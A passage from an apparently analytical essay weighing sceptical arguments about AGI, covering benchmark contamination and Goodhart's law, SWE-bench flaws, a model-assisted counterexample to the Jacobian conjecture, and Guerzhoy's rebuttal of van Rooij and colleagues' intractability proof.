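They cite similar problems elsewhere. Some models can guess a wrong answer that researchers have hidden from a multiple-choice question, which is hard to do without having seen the question before. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects contamination in every setting. Models that mark other models' work tend to favour long answers and impressive-looking citations. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best score. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure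 stops being a good one once people aim for it.

Much of this criticism is sound, and Sarma and colleagues share the worry, noting that leading benchmarks often become too easy for models within two years. But of the two main faults in SWE-bench Verified, contamination inflates scores, while tests that reject correct solutions lower them. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If correct solutions to all of them failed, even a perfect programmer who hadn't seen the answers would score only about 84%.

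Better evidence comes from problems whose answers nobody knew. One is the Jacobian conjecture, which mathematicians had tried to settle for decades. It is about maps that turn each point $(x, y, z)$ into another using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another map of this kind can undo the first, so no two points can end up in the same place.

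In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had been working with Anthropic's Fable model, announced a counterexample:

$$F(x,y,z) = \begin{pmatrix} (1+xy)^3 z + y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy) \\ y + 3x(1+xy)^2 z + 3xy^2(4+3xy) \\ 2x - 3x^2y - x^3z \end{pmatrix}$$

Its determinant is $-2$ everywhere, but it sends both $(1, 0, 2)$ and $(0, 6, -142)$ to $(2, 6, 0)$. A patient student can check this by hand. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that several independent mathematicians have verified the result.

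Contamination can't explain this result, because there was no existing answer that could have leaked. But it was a joint effort in which a person chose the problem, and we can't tell from one success how many other problems the model failed to solve.

The counterexample does not refute Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem either. A computer with enough time could find any counterexample of this kind by trying every possibility in turn, so Penrose never had to deny that a machine could find one. But it does weaken his broader prediction that a computer's lack of understanding would show. Trying maps at random would almost certainly never have found this one, and a system that can help to find it has at least a very good substitute for understanding.

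Landgrebe and Smith expect machines to fail on anything missing from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, since Astra has solved games it had never seen. A more charitable reading is that machines will fail when their surroundings keep changing in ways that training didn't cover. Landgrebe and Smith cite a 2025 Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking*, in which reasoning models did well on short logic puzzles but failed on longer ones. Critics replied that some of the longer puzzles had no solution, and that others required the model to write out thousands of moves without a mistake, which most people couldn't do either.

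As evidence from real work, they say that code written by language models causes too many errors and outages, and cite problems at Amazon in March 2026. But they also say in a footnote that such models are very effective in software engineering if people review their output carefully. Both can be true, because a company may get a lot of useful code from a system that it can't yet trust to work alone. An AGI would need to be about as trustworthy as a competent employee.

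Landgrebe and Smith accept that a bad benchmark can't show whether a system has an ability, and they don't claim that such benchmarks prove their case.

### Is human-like behaviour too hard to learn?

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that no amount of progress on tests will lead to AGI in the near future. They accept that thinking is a form of computation. Their claim is that learning to behave like a person from examples is intractable, meaning that the resources required grow so quickly with the complexity of the situations that nobody could ever supply them.

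They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. It takes $n$ bits to describe a situation $s$. Of all the possible behaviours $B$, a smaller set $B_s$ would be human-like in that situation. Her task is to find a program $A$, no longer than some fixed length, for which

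$$\Pr\left[A(s) \in B_s\right] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

The fraction on the right is the score she would get by choosing behaviours at random. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, it is 1%, and her program has to beat that by only a small margin, $\epsilon(n)$. She doesn't even have to succeed every time she tries. The proof that she can't do this efficiently goes roughly as follows:

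1. Consider an artificial problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies examples of questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program gets every answer right, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Earlier work by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that finding out which is true is intractable.
2. Suppose Dr Ingenia had an efficient learning method. Give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance instead of human behaviour.
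3. Test the program it produces on new examples, and repeat the process several times. If a program beats chance, the first possibility is true. If none does, the second almost certainly is.
4. Her method would then solve an intractable problem efficiently, which is a contradiction. So no such method exists.

Like most results of this kind, the proof assumes that some problems have no efficient solution even though proposed answers are quick to check. Computer scientists generally believe this but haven't proved it.

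Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in the second step. At the start of the argument, $\mathcal{D}$ describes how people behave, but the examples in Perfect-vs-Chance can come from any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample, and most of those look nothing like human behaviour. A method might learn well from people and still be useless on the artificial examples. The proof therefore shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which computer scientists already knew.

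He illustrates the problem by replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics doesn't change, so the same proof would show that computers can't learn to label those photographs, which they learned to do more than a decade ago. It would also show that they can't learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. A chess player's moves follow the rules of chess, and sentences mostly follow grammar. By contrast, a cryptographic function scrambles its input so thoroughly that a learner can get almost nothing from examples. Guerzhoy argues that a successful proof that human-like behaviour is hard to learn would have to define that behaviour precisely, then show that it is hard to learn even for a system whose built-in assumptions suit it. He doesn't claim to have shown that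 such behaviour is easy to learn.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out complicated algorithms, perhaps including some that are impossible to learn from their results. Guerzhoy replies that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that learning may be much easier for a machine that also sees the written steps. If someone encrypts a message with a secret random key, neither a machine nor another person can learn to predict the result without the key.

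Children are a further reason to doubt that the task is intractable. Every child learns to behave like a human being from a limited number of examples, in less than 20 years. Inherited assumptions make this possible, but if Zador's arithmetic is right, they all fit into 750 megabytes. So an efficient learner of human behaviour exists. The theorem doesn't help to determine whether engineers can find another one, which is the original question behind the history objection.

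The rebuttal appeared in the journal *Computational Brain & Behavior* in 2026, and van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a reply. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) added an argument from evolution. If producing beings with human-level language were intractable for any physical process, then evolution must have had exponentially good luck, which an observation selection effect may hide from us. Guerzhoy finds it easier to believe that computer scientists are wrong about which problems are hard.

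That choice may not be necessary, because intractability concerns how quickly the required computation grows as problems get larger, and evolution had to solve only one problem of one size. It could have done so without unusual luck even if much larger versions were infeasible. For the same reason, even a repaired version of van Rooij and colleagues' proof would show only that learning eventually requires an impossible amount of computation as situations grow more complex. It would not show that this happens before situations become as complex as the ones people deal with.
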